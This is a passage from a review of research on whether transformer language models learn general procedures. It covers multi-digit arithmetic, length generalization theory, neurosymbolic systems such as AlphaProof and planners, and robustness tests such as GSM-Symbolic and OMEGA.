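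To get this result, the researchers had to know which intermediate values would help, and they trained and tested the network only on four-digit numbers. The result therefore shows that a transformer can learn the whole calculation for four digits, but not that what it learned would extend to five. They also found that bigger networks did not help, but this holds only for the sizes they tried, since they report that another team reached 95% by training a model with two billion parameters.

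### How models multiply in 2026

Language models still struggle with slightly longer numbers when they don't write out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but that leading models cannot solve five-digit ones. Its tests included Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

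Small models reach their limit sooner. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models with roughly one to three billion parameters on 16,991 problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall but only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems. Its answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. Bai's successful network also separated odd and even digits internally. But the Llama and Gemma models in the study showed no such pattern, so it is not a general feature of transformers.

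*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found signs that the larger ones rely less on memory. The small models did clearly better on multiplications that appeared in a body of text, as one would expect if they were recalling answers. The larger models made no errors on a wider range of problems, but having to carry reduced their accuracy more than it did for the small ones. A carry should not make an answer harder to recall, so this suggests that the larger models were doing more of the calculation themselves.

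It is harder to judge how well leading models multiply with written steps because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, commercial systems often use tools for larger calculations. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model multiplied the numbers itself. Experiments with small networks show that the size of each written step matters. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with about 10.6 million parameters, trained to write out multiplications, reliably learned the partial products but failed when they had to add as many as nine terms at once without writing subtotals. For long division, a curriculum that broke the work down digit by digit raised accuracy from 4% to 60% on development tests.

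### Predicting which procedures extend

Transformers extend some procedures to longer problems quite easily. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to predict which ones. It introduces RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program has no loops and can do very little with positions. It can check which of two tokens comes first or move to the neighbouring token, but it cannot find the middle of the text.

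*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer will probably extend a procedure to longer problems if a short RASP-L program carries it out at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only at the training lengths.

Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5. The program finds the two numbers, reads the last number written, and adds one unless it has reached the end. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count through sequences of 100 almost perfectly.

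Ordinary addition does not meet these conditions. To add two long numbers, the network has to find the digits that belong in the same column, which requires arithmetic on positions. Carries also move from right to left, while the network writes its answer from left to right. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on addition did no better than chance on problems just five tokens longer than those in training.

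The conjecture had no proof, partly because nobody had fully defined RASP-L. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalized the idea using a related language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions that meet a condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. It can therefore check whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, and the theory predicts that transformers trained on this task with short strings will also succeed on longer ones. But no C-RASP program can compute parity, which means checking whether the number of 1s is even, so the theory doesn't guarantee that transformers will generalize to longer strings on that task.

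The guarantee applies to an idealised learner that considers longer and longer inputs. At each stage, it chooses nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to half that stage's maximum length. If one algorithm of limited complexity works at every length, only finitely many algorithms are at least as simple, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

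Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In one set of tests, the networks had to learn the rules for 17 simple families of strings. The researchers had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the families and proved that none exists for the other four. The networks handled longer strings from the 13 families but failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division for networks trained on strings of up to 200 tokens and tested on strings of up to 500.

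These predictions are more precise than the earlier results about expressivity. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle express every task in one such set of tests, but how well they extend the tasks to longer problems varies as C-RASP predicts.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but reports a proof that no general method can calculate how long the training problems must be for every C-RASP program. Real training also differs from the theory's idealised learner. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be enough to make a task easy to learn, because a large network starts out with many computations mixed together and may not find the right one.

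### Helping networks match up the digits

The theory suggests that changing how a task is written can make it easier. Zhou and colleagues tried this with addition. They put the units digit of the answer first, so that the network could work out each carry just before it needed it. They also put a letter before every digit to mark its column. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9", where "b" marks the units and "a" the tens. The network could then find digits in the same column by looking for matching letters, which is the same kind of lookup that an induction head performs.

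The researchers tested the networks on sums with the longest possible chains of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Once the training problems were longer than about 40 digits, most networks answered all the 50-digit test sums correctly. Networks given the letters but the normal digit order could not extend to these sums at all until the researchers added many more long chains of carries to the training data. The networks could also solve parity when they wrote down, after each 1, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even.

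Position coupling, which Hanseul Cho and colleagues proposed in 2024, matches up the digits without adding letters. A transformer normally receives a separate code for each position in the text. Position coupling instead gives all the units digits one code, all the tens digits another, and so on. The network then has much less to learn, but someone has to know which digits belong together. This is easy in a set of sums and much harder in ordinary text, where a number might be a price, a date or part of a telephone number.

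*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) makes a more radical change by laying out the digit products on a grid. It argues that digits seem far apart in multiplication only because transformers read them in a single line. On the grid, each step of the calculation needs only nearby cells, and a model that repeats the same local step needs just 321 parameters. This result helps explain why multiplication is hard for a transformer, but a designer has to choose the layout.

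### Practising on slightly longer problems

Another remedy is to train the model on examples it generates itself. A model that can reliably add ten-digit numbers generates answers to eleven-digit problems. A filter removes answers that seem wrong, the model trains on the rest, and the process repeats with twelve digits. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists a self-improvement method by Lee and colleagues (2025) among the proposed solutions for arithmetic.

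The method works only if the model can already solve some problems slightly longer than those it was trained on. A model that got every eleven-digit sum wrong would have no correct answers to learn from. The method also depends on how well the check catches wrong answers. If 98% of the new answers are right and the check catches nine out of ten wrong ones, only about 0.2% of the new training examples contain errors. But if the check works by comparing several attempts, it will miss any mistake the model makes consistently, and the model will then train on that mistake in the next round. A program that does the arithmetic would catch every error, but it could also produce the training examples directly. The method is therefore most useful where solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

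### How far the remedies have got

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that it is still hard to get transformers to extend a procedure reliably to much longer problems, even with carefully tuned position codes and training. It avoids this difficulty on Sudoku puzzles by having the model summarise its work periodically. Each stretch of reasoning is then about as long as those in training, although the total can be orders of magnitude longer.

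More specialised designs can extend much further. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) improved on standard methods by letting the number of loops depend on the problem. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained small controllers, called DFSTs, on additions of up to three digits and multiplications of up to five. Several then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit ones, the longest tested. But success varied with the training schedule, and further training did not always help. These controllers show that a few short examples can be enough to learn a very general procedure, but not that a language model would learn it from ordinary text.

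### Architecture, position coding or training

When transformers fail to multiply numbers of a fixed size, the main cause is how they were trained. Bai's two-layer network failed with one training signal and succeeded with another. The much larger GPT2-XL failed even though it was trained on about a thousand times as many problems.

Position coding causes much of the difficulty with longer numbers. Huang and colleagues prove that no single transformer can add numbers of every length if it uses positions only in the restricted ways their theory allows. It would have to grow, for example in depth or precision, as the numbers got longer. Column letters remove much of this difficulty without changing the architecture, but for sums in the normal digit order they were not enough until the training data also contained more long chains of carries.

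Whether a network learns a procedure that extends to longer problems also depends partly on its architecture, which affects which procedures are easy to learn. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. Huang and colleagues note that LSTMs had performed strongly on all 17 families of strings, while transformers failed to extend to longer strings in four of them. An LSTM can keep a running record of whether a count is odd or even, but a transformer has to write that record down or learn a parallel method.

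The evidence supports the claim that ordinary training often fails to teach transformers procedures that extend to longer problems, but not the claim that transformers cannot carry out long procedures. Most of the successful remedies relied on a person who already understood the task to supply the column letters, the intermediate totals or the layout. A generally intelligent system would have to work out such aids for itself when it met an unfamiliar procedure, as people did when they invented long multiplication.

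## Adding programs, planners and proof checkers

A model doesn't have to carry out long multiplication itself if it can hand the work to a program that never loses a carry. Engineers join neural networks to symbolic machinery in three main ways, which differ in what passes between the parts:

- The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output.
- The model proposes steps of a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them.
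- A network works out what is in front of it, and a planner searches for a series of actions that leads from there to the goal.

### Writing a program

To follow a ball from place 5 through a thousand swaps, a model with an interpreter can write seven lines of Python instead of a thousand intermediate results:

```
place = 5
for a, b in swaps:
    if place == a:
        place = b
    elif place == b:
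        place = a
print(place)
```

For each swap, the interpreter assigns the two places to a and b. If the ball is in one of them, the program moves it to the other ("elif" means "otherwise, if"). With the swaps "2 and 5" and then "2 and 3", the ball goes from 5 to 2 to 3, and the program prints 3. The harness adds this output to the model's input, and the model then answers.

The interpreter binds each variable exactly, and the same seven lines work for a million swaps. But the model has to write the rule correctly. If it wrote "if" instead of "elif" in the fifth line, the second swap would move the ball from 2 to 3 and back, and the program would print 2. The interpreter would report no error. The model could also make a mistake copying a thousand swaps into the program, unless the harness supplies them in a file for the program to read.

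Ordinary code can also restrict what a model writes. Infobae reports that in August 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. In the company's test, training alone achieved this 93% of the time. Adding code that blocks any departure from the format raised the figure to 100%, although a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong.

### Checking a proof

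Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", a mathematician splits the premise into a proof of P and a proof of Q, then joins them in the opposite order. This works for any P and Q, so it is an algebraic rule of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Users usually build proofs from tactics, which are small programs that each advance the argument. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

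Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs:

1. A transformer with 3 billion parameters reads what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
2. Lean tries the tactics and rejects any that fail.
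3. A search program uses the transformer's estimates to choose which of the resulting positions to explore next.
4. When nothing remains to be shown, the kernel checks the complete proof.

AlphaProof's transformer first trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on its successes. Mistranslated problems were still useful for training, because Lean could check a proof or disproof of the resulting statement.

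At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It needed two to three days of computation for each problem it solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, which was in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold.

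Lean guaranteed that these proofs were valid, but it did not find them. Hubert and colleagues' results during training help separate Lean's contribution from the transformer's, because Lean's kernel did the same job throughout while the transformer learned. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems in a search of only 300 simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. The transformer had become much better at choosing steps for problems outside its training set, although it needed Lean's feedback to learn.

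Other systems have since gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean-based agents each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that some systems have formalised solutions to open research problems.

### Planning for a robot

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University, 2026) compared a hybrid system with neural robot controllers on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A simulated robot arm had to move a tower of blocks between three marked areas.

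The neural controllers were two versions of π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". The other received the correct instruction for each step from an external planner, so it was not a purely neural system. Each version trained on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete solutions with three blocks.

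The hybrid trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. A logic solver used these demonstrations, and labels that people had given to the steps, to infer what must be true before each kind of move and what the move changes. In the tests, one network located the blocks, a conventional planner worked out the moves, and other networks controlled the arm.

| | Hybrid | π0 with one command | π0 with correct instructions |
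|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes, while training either version of π0 took around 40 hours and about 80 times as much energy. The π0 figures cover only its further training for this task, not its original training.

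Most of the difference in the three-block result could come from how accurately the robot moves the blocks rather than from planning. The puzzle takes seven moves. If errors were independent, 87% accuracy per move would produce a success rate of 0.87⁷ = 38%, and 99% accuracy would produce 93%. These are close to the measured rates of 34% and 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to inaccurate movements, such as repeatedly missing a block, rather than to moves in the wrong order. The version with correct instructions failed every time, so a good plan was not enough.

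The four-block puzzle is better evidence of a failure to generalise, because no demonstration had shown a complete four-block solution. Both versions of π0 tended to start by moving the top block to the right-hand area instead of the middle area, as if there were only three blocks. One did this even though its instructions named the middle area. Both versions seem to have learned a particular series of movements rather than a rule for moving any block to any place.

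Marcus calls vision-language-action models a newer variant of language models, and thinks the study vindicates the Apple paper on the Tower of Hanoi. Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, also likens the two kinds of model in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, because both rely on statistics from large training sets. But π0 has to control an arm, which is where it mostly failed. It also has a small language component and doesn't write out intermediate steps.

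In a more relevant test from the same study, the researchers gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the starting and final positions, and it produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. An 84% success rate is still poor for such a small puzzle, and a conventional planner would do better. But GPT-5's result shows that π0's score is weak evidence of how well a leading language model can plan, even one from 2025.

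Some neural robot controllers do well on long tasks. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that a different training method raised one controller's success rate on a set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. The tasks did not include the Tower of Hanoi, so the result doesn't show that the controller could have solved that puzzle with four blocks.

The strongest case for adding a planner comes from systems in which a language model translates a task into a formal problem for the planner to solve. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that can read images gathers the relevant facts about a simulated home and writes them as a planning problem. These hybrids completed 90.3% to 99.5% of tasks in two test environments. They did much better than models that chose their actions directly or reasoned in writing, and a small model with a planner was more reliable than a much larger model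 without one.

### Whether coding agents are already neurosymbolic

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Infobae, the leak contained more than 500,000 lines of the harness, the software around the model, but none of the model itself. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where a condition determines what the program does next. He considers this classical symbolic AI and says that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He also counts AlphaProof and any model that runs code as neurosymbolic.

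Marcus took the same view in a World Science Festival interview, saying that the harness "is really symbolic AI". His use of the word has some support, since Scientific American also counts if–then statements and Python as symbolic. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe neuro-symbolic AI as a "broad church" and argue that it offers the most promising route to robust reasoning.

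The obvious reply is that people also use paper and computers. On Hacker News, the commenter anuramat argued that such tools are not part of the machine that learns: "I don't consider myself to be symbolic, even though I also use python". Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar allowance, noting that people reason better with pencil and paper. If a mathematician who uses a computer is still doing the mathematics, a model that decides to write a program, writes it and interprets the result deserves some of the credit too.

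How much credit depends on who supplied the rule.

| System | What supplies the rule | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the swap program | The model | A Python interpreter |
| AlphaProof | People wrote Lean's logic, and the transformer chooses each step | Lean |
| Tufts robot | A solver infers it from labelled demonstrations | A planner |
| Million-move Tower of Hanoi system | People | The model, one move at a time |

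A model that writes the swap program has expressed a rule over variables, and nobody prepared the interpreter for that puzzle. The program is evidence about the model itself, even though the interpreter applies the rule. The million-move system shows only that a model could apply a rule people gave it.

Marcus's definition is also too broad. If surrounding a network with ordinary software makes it neurosymbolic, then every chatbot has always been neurosymbolic, because a conventional program appends each token to the text and starts the next pass. Nobody would have accepted that loop as an answer to Marcus's argument in 2001.

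The disagreement is therefore largely about whether "transformer language models lack these abilities" refers to a model alone or to the whole system. A test without tools can support the claim about the model, but it doesn't show that an agent with an interpreter will fail. An agent's success also doesn't show that its model could have done the work without tools.

Part of the dispute is empirical. Marcus claims that symbolic additions, not scaling, made Claude Code better, and this could be tested by changing the model and the harness separately. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's source code is harness, but this figure doesn't measure how much the harness contributes, because the source code doesn't include the model's weights and many of its lines deal with permissions, tools and memory.

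*Harness Engineering* (2026) compares eleven coding agents, some with a thousand times as much code as others, and finds that more sophisticated control loops do not predict better results. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a minimal loop, has a reported success rate of at least 74% on a standard set of software problems, compared with 77.6% for OpenHands, which has a far more elaborate loop, and 72.7% for Claude Code. The developers supplied these figures themselves, and differences between the underlying models could hide an effect of the harness.

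Some evidence also suggests that better models need less support. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, according to Infobae. He said that, apart from the visual interface, nearly everything left concerns security, permissions and automatic checks. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, a better harness can raise a model's score considerably, but newer models have also improved greatly with the same minimal harness. Marcus is right that the harness matters, but the evidence does not support attributing all of the improvement to it.

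### What the tools leave to the model

A proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a problem concerns a number greater than 2 and less than 3, and someone accidentally writes "greater than 3 and less than 2". No such number exists, so the proof checker Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a widely used set of test problems because some of the formal statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions.

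At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. One combinatorics problem was so hard to translate that they failed on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator got three of the five problems right. On a separate set of 50 Olympiad problems, its single best attempt was correct for 60%. The rate was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics.

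Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. Lean cannot check a proof of "the answer is X" until something has proposed X. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore used Python to help generate 500 candidate answers to each of these problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

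Businesses face the same difficulty when they want to prove that software is correct. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services, says in El Español's *El futuro de la inteligencia artificial es neurosimbólico, no estadístico* (2026) that deciding what to prove was traditionally by far the hardest part. He now has language models read documents and draft the formal requirements. The drafts are imperfect but make it much easier to start.

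In these hybrids, the neural network often does what earlier symbolic systems could not. The expert systems of the 1980s could save a company tens of millions of dollars a year, but people had to enter every rule, and the systems failed in situations that nobody had foreseen. A planner similarly fails without a description of the blocks and their positions. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was built for one purpose and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each situation requires.

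Mathematical research poses a further problem because it involves inventing new concepts as well as proving things about existing ones. Competition problems draw on a fixed set of ideas, according to Hubert and colleagues, who regard a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful as an open question. A proof checker cannot supply that sense because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

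### Building algebra into the network

Some researchers want to build symbolic operations into the network instead of giving the model external tools. One approach translates the model's internal vectors into a symbolic code and then applies rules to the code. The translator has to recover the right symbols, because even an exact rule for addition will give the wrong answer if it receives 374 instead of 347.

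Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026), in *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, improved this translation step. Earlier systems applied a linear formula to the vector for a single token. Dhanraj and Eliasmith used a small transformer that takes in the vectors for several tokens, since information about a number may be spread over all of them. Average accuracy on three-digit arithmetic questions with varied wording rose from 53.6% to 93.1%. This compares two translators, so it does not show how much a symbolic code improves on an ordinary language model, or whether it would help outside arithmetic.

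Categorical deep learning, which Bruno Gavranović and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more ambitious. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the ways of combining them, to specify which rules a network must obey whatever its weights are. A simple rule of this kind is

f(π(x)) = π(f(x))

where *f* is the network and π is any swap of names. If someone exchanges red and blue throughout the question, the network has to exchange red and blue in its answer. Lake and Baroni's network solved some phrases only under certain pairings of words and colours, which could not happen in a network that obeyed this rule.

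Researchers already know how to build in symmetries like this one, in which the change to the input can be undone. Categorical deep learning is an attempt to extend the method to operations that lose information, such as addition, where a total of 8 could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. So far it is mainly a theory of how to design networks, and it has not produced a rival to today's language models.

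Building in a rule guarantees how the network will generalise, but the designer has to know that the rule is correct. Colours are interchangeable in an invented language. In ordinary text, swapping "Paris" and "Rome" throughout a question about Ann's holiday should only swap them in the answer, but swapping them in "Paris is the capital of France" makes a true sentence false. A general-purpose network would have to learn when names are interchangeable.

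## Performance on unfamiliar mathematics and puzzles

Names are usually interchangeable in arithmetic word problems. If Ann buys three pens at $2 each, she spends $6, and so would Bill. The numbers can change too, as long as the method still applies. A model that has learned the method should solve every version, but one that remembers a published solution may fail when the details change.

Researchers test models on problems that are new in some way, and what a success shows depends on what was new. A familiar problem with new numbers tests whether a model's rule covers new values. A problem that needs two familiar methods at once tests whether the model can recombine what it knows. An unsolved research problem may require not only recombination but also an idea nobody has had before.

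### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with variable names and numbers. One question is about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. If a call lasts *n* minutes and the price falls from *p* to *q* after *m* minutes, the cost is

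mp + (n − m)q

If a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. The calculation follows an algebraic rule, and a model that has the rule can handle any prices. Researchers generated 50 versions of each question and gave them to 25 models, along with eight solved examples. The models wrote out their steps.

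They also made the questions longer. In one version of the phone question, the price falls again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the answer becomes $18. In another set of questions, they added a clause that was not supposed to affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
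|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New numbers caused more trouble than new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. This conclusion goes beyond what the second and third columns of scores support. GPT-4o did equally well with new names and numbers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with two more clauses as without them. The small models, however, had serious trouble with longer questions. When the researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, it improved slightly on such questions but became worse at questions with two extra clauses.

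Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the original analysis treated a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although 100 questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Phi-3-mini scored 85% on those questions. If each question is an independent trial, the standard error of that score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. The drop to 80.7% is then only 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a fifth of the time.

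Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will get every version of it right, so any variation between versions counts against a model. This standard is very strict, and they acknowledge that people also vary, though they think only slightly on such easy questions. Variation between versions is evidence that a model uses its method unreliably, which is the third sense of "lack". It isn't evidence that the model has no method, because a model that remembered only the published answer would get nearly all the new versions wrong.

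In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models more thoroughly, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models performed significantly differently when the names and numbers changed, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

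The remaining failures had different causes. Gemma-2b stopped having trouble when the solved examples began by listing the known quantities and what to find, which suggests that it had difficulty keeping track of what each number referred to. Phi-2 stopped having trouble when it wrote a Python function and left the arithmetic to an interpreter. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. The researchers inferred these explanations from the models' answers and didn't look inside the networks.

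Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning errors. That is fair when testing whether a model can work out what to calculate. But addition is a rule that applies to any numbers, so a model that adds small numbers more accurately than large ones has not fully learned it.

### Clauses that should not matter

Adding irrelevant clauses to the questions often lowered accuracy by far too much to be chance, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest those questions. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most models did no better when they were first shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause.

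*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous, because a reader may reasonably assume that a question mentions the small kiwis for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these questions, so the post's experiment used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to write irrelevant clauses for 945 questions, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. One rejected clause said that reviewers had found three of a basketball player's baskets to be worth two points instead of three, which could change his total.

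On the full set of questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 that passed the filter, it fell by at most two percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the same version that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested, so its better result must come from the choice of questions rather than from progress in AI since 2024.

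A language model selected which clauses to keep, so the selection may have removed those that confuse language models, whether or not they would confuse a person. When Claude Opus was used to select from the same clauses, it kept 36% instead of 12%. The drops were still not significant, but a sample of this size could easily miss a small real drop.

Ambiguity explains some of the drop in the 2024 results, perhaps most of it, but not every mistake. One question gave today's prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked how much someone should pay now, but o1-preview reduced the prices by 10%. Whether or not a question was ambiguous, the models could usually do the arithmetic once they had chosen the quantities, so the failures were more in deciding which facts mattered than in applying a rule.

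### Skills learned separately

A more direct test of recombination is to teach a model two skills and then give it problems that need both. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with problems from 40 computer-generated families in areas such as algebra and geometry. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The 1,000 training problems used the skills separately, and the test problems combined them.

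The model became much better at many of the separate skills. On problems about rotating polygons, for example, its accuracy rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On problems that combined two skills, it usually gained about six points or less. Its accuracy on the two best pairs rose by 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a similar one.

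Some of the combined problems required more than the two skills, however. In one case, the model practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial (the ordinary numbers at which it equals zero). The test was to find the highest common factor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. The first polynomial's only real root is 1 and the second's are 2 and −2, so someone who compared only the real roots would conclude that the polynomials had no common factor. The solver has to realise that factors without real roots also count. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a solver could not do by applying one skill after the other, so the failures may partly reflect a lack of mathematical insight.

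In another experiment, the test problems looked like the training problems but needed a different approach. Reinforcement learning rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. On one set of matrix problems, accuracy on the unconventional versions fell from 70% to about 40%, apparently because training had strengthened a method that did not suit them.

Sun and colleagues also gave OMEGA's problems to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. In more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the easiest problems, it had found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. On harder matrix problems, it used a smaller share of its reasoning for calculation and a larger share for guessing, even though its calculations were usually right. This is another case of a model failing to use a method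 it seemed to have. The results are weak evidence about current models because the models tested are old.

### Practice at combining

The models in OMEGA never practised combining skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model does. Their functions change strings of letters. In an invented example, *f* reverses a string and *g* adds "x" to the end, so applying *f* and then *g* turns "abc" into "cbax". They first taught a model what each function did. Reinforcement learning on single functions then made it better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

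When reinforcement learning included simple combinations of functions, the model learned to handle new combinations, including ones with more functions than any in that training. It could also combine skills in a different task without having practised this there, provided it already knew the separate skills. Ordinary next-word training on the same data produced none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill, in this case combining old ones, rather than only making a model use its existing skills more often.

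*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in tasks such as list editing. For example, a model starts with 1, 2, 3 and inserts 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. It then deletes the item at position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single edits did little for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both sequences and single edits. Single-edit training helped little with sequences partly because errors accumulate and partly because lists that have been edited several times look different from the lists in that training.

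The asymmetry was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. The accuracy of models trained only on the separate steps soon fell to almost zero on these tasks, although they performed the steps themselves almost perfectly. Models trained on whole tasks did much better, but their accuracy also fell sharply on larger problems.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model had to solve a series of short problems, using each answer in the next. When its earlier training included some two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning had no effect. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan's result.

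One possible explanation is the difficulty of the practice problems. A model that has never combined anything may occasionally solve a two-step problem by trial and error, but it will almost never solve a four-step one, so it has almost no successes to learn from. The models trained only on long railway lines had the same problem.

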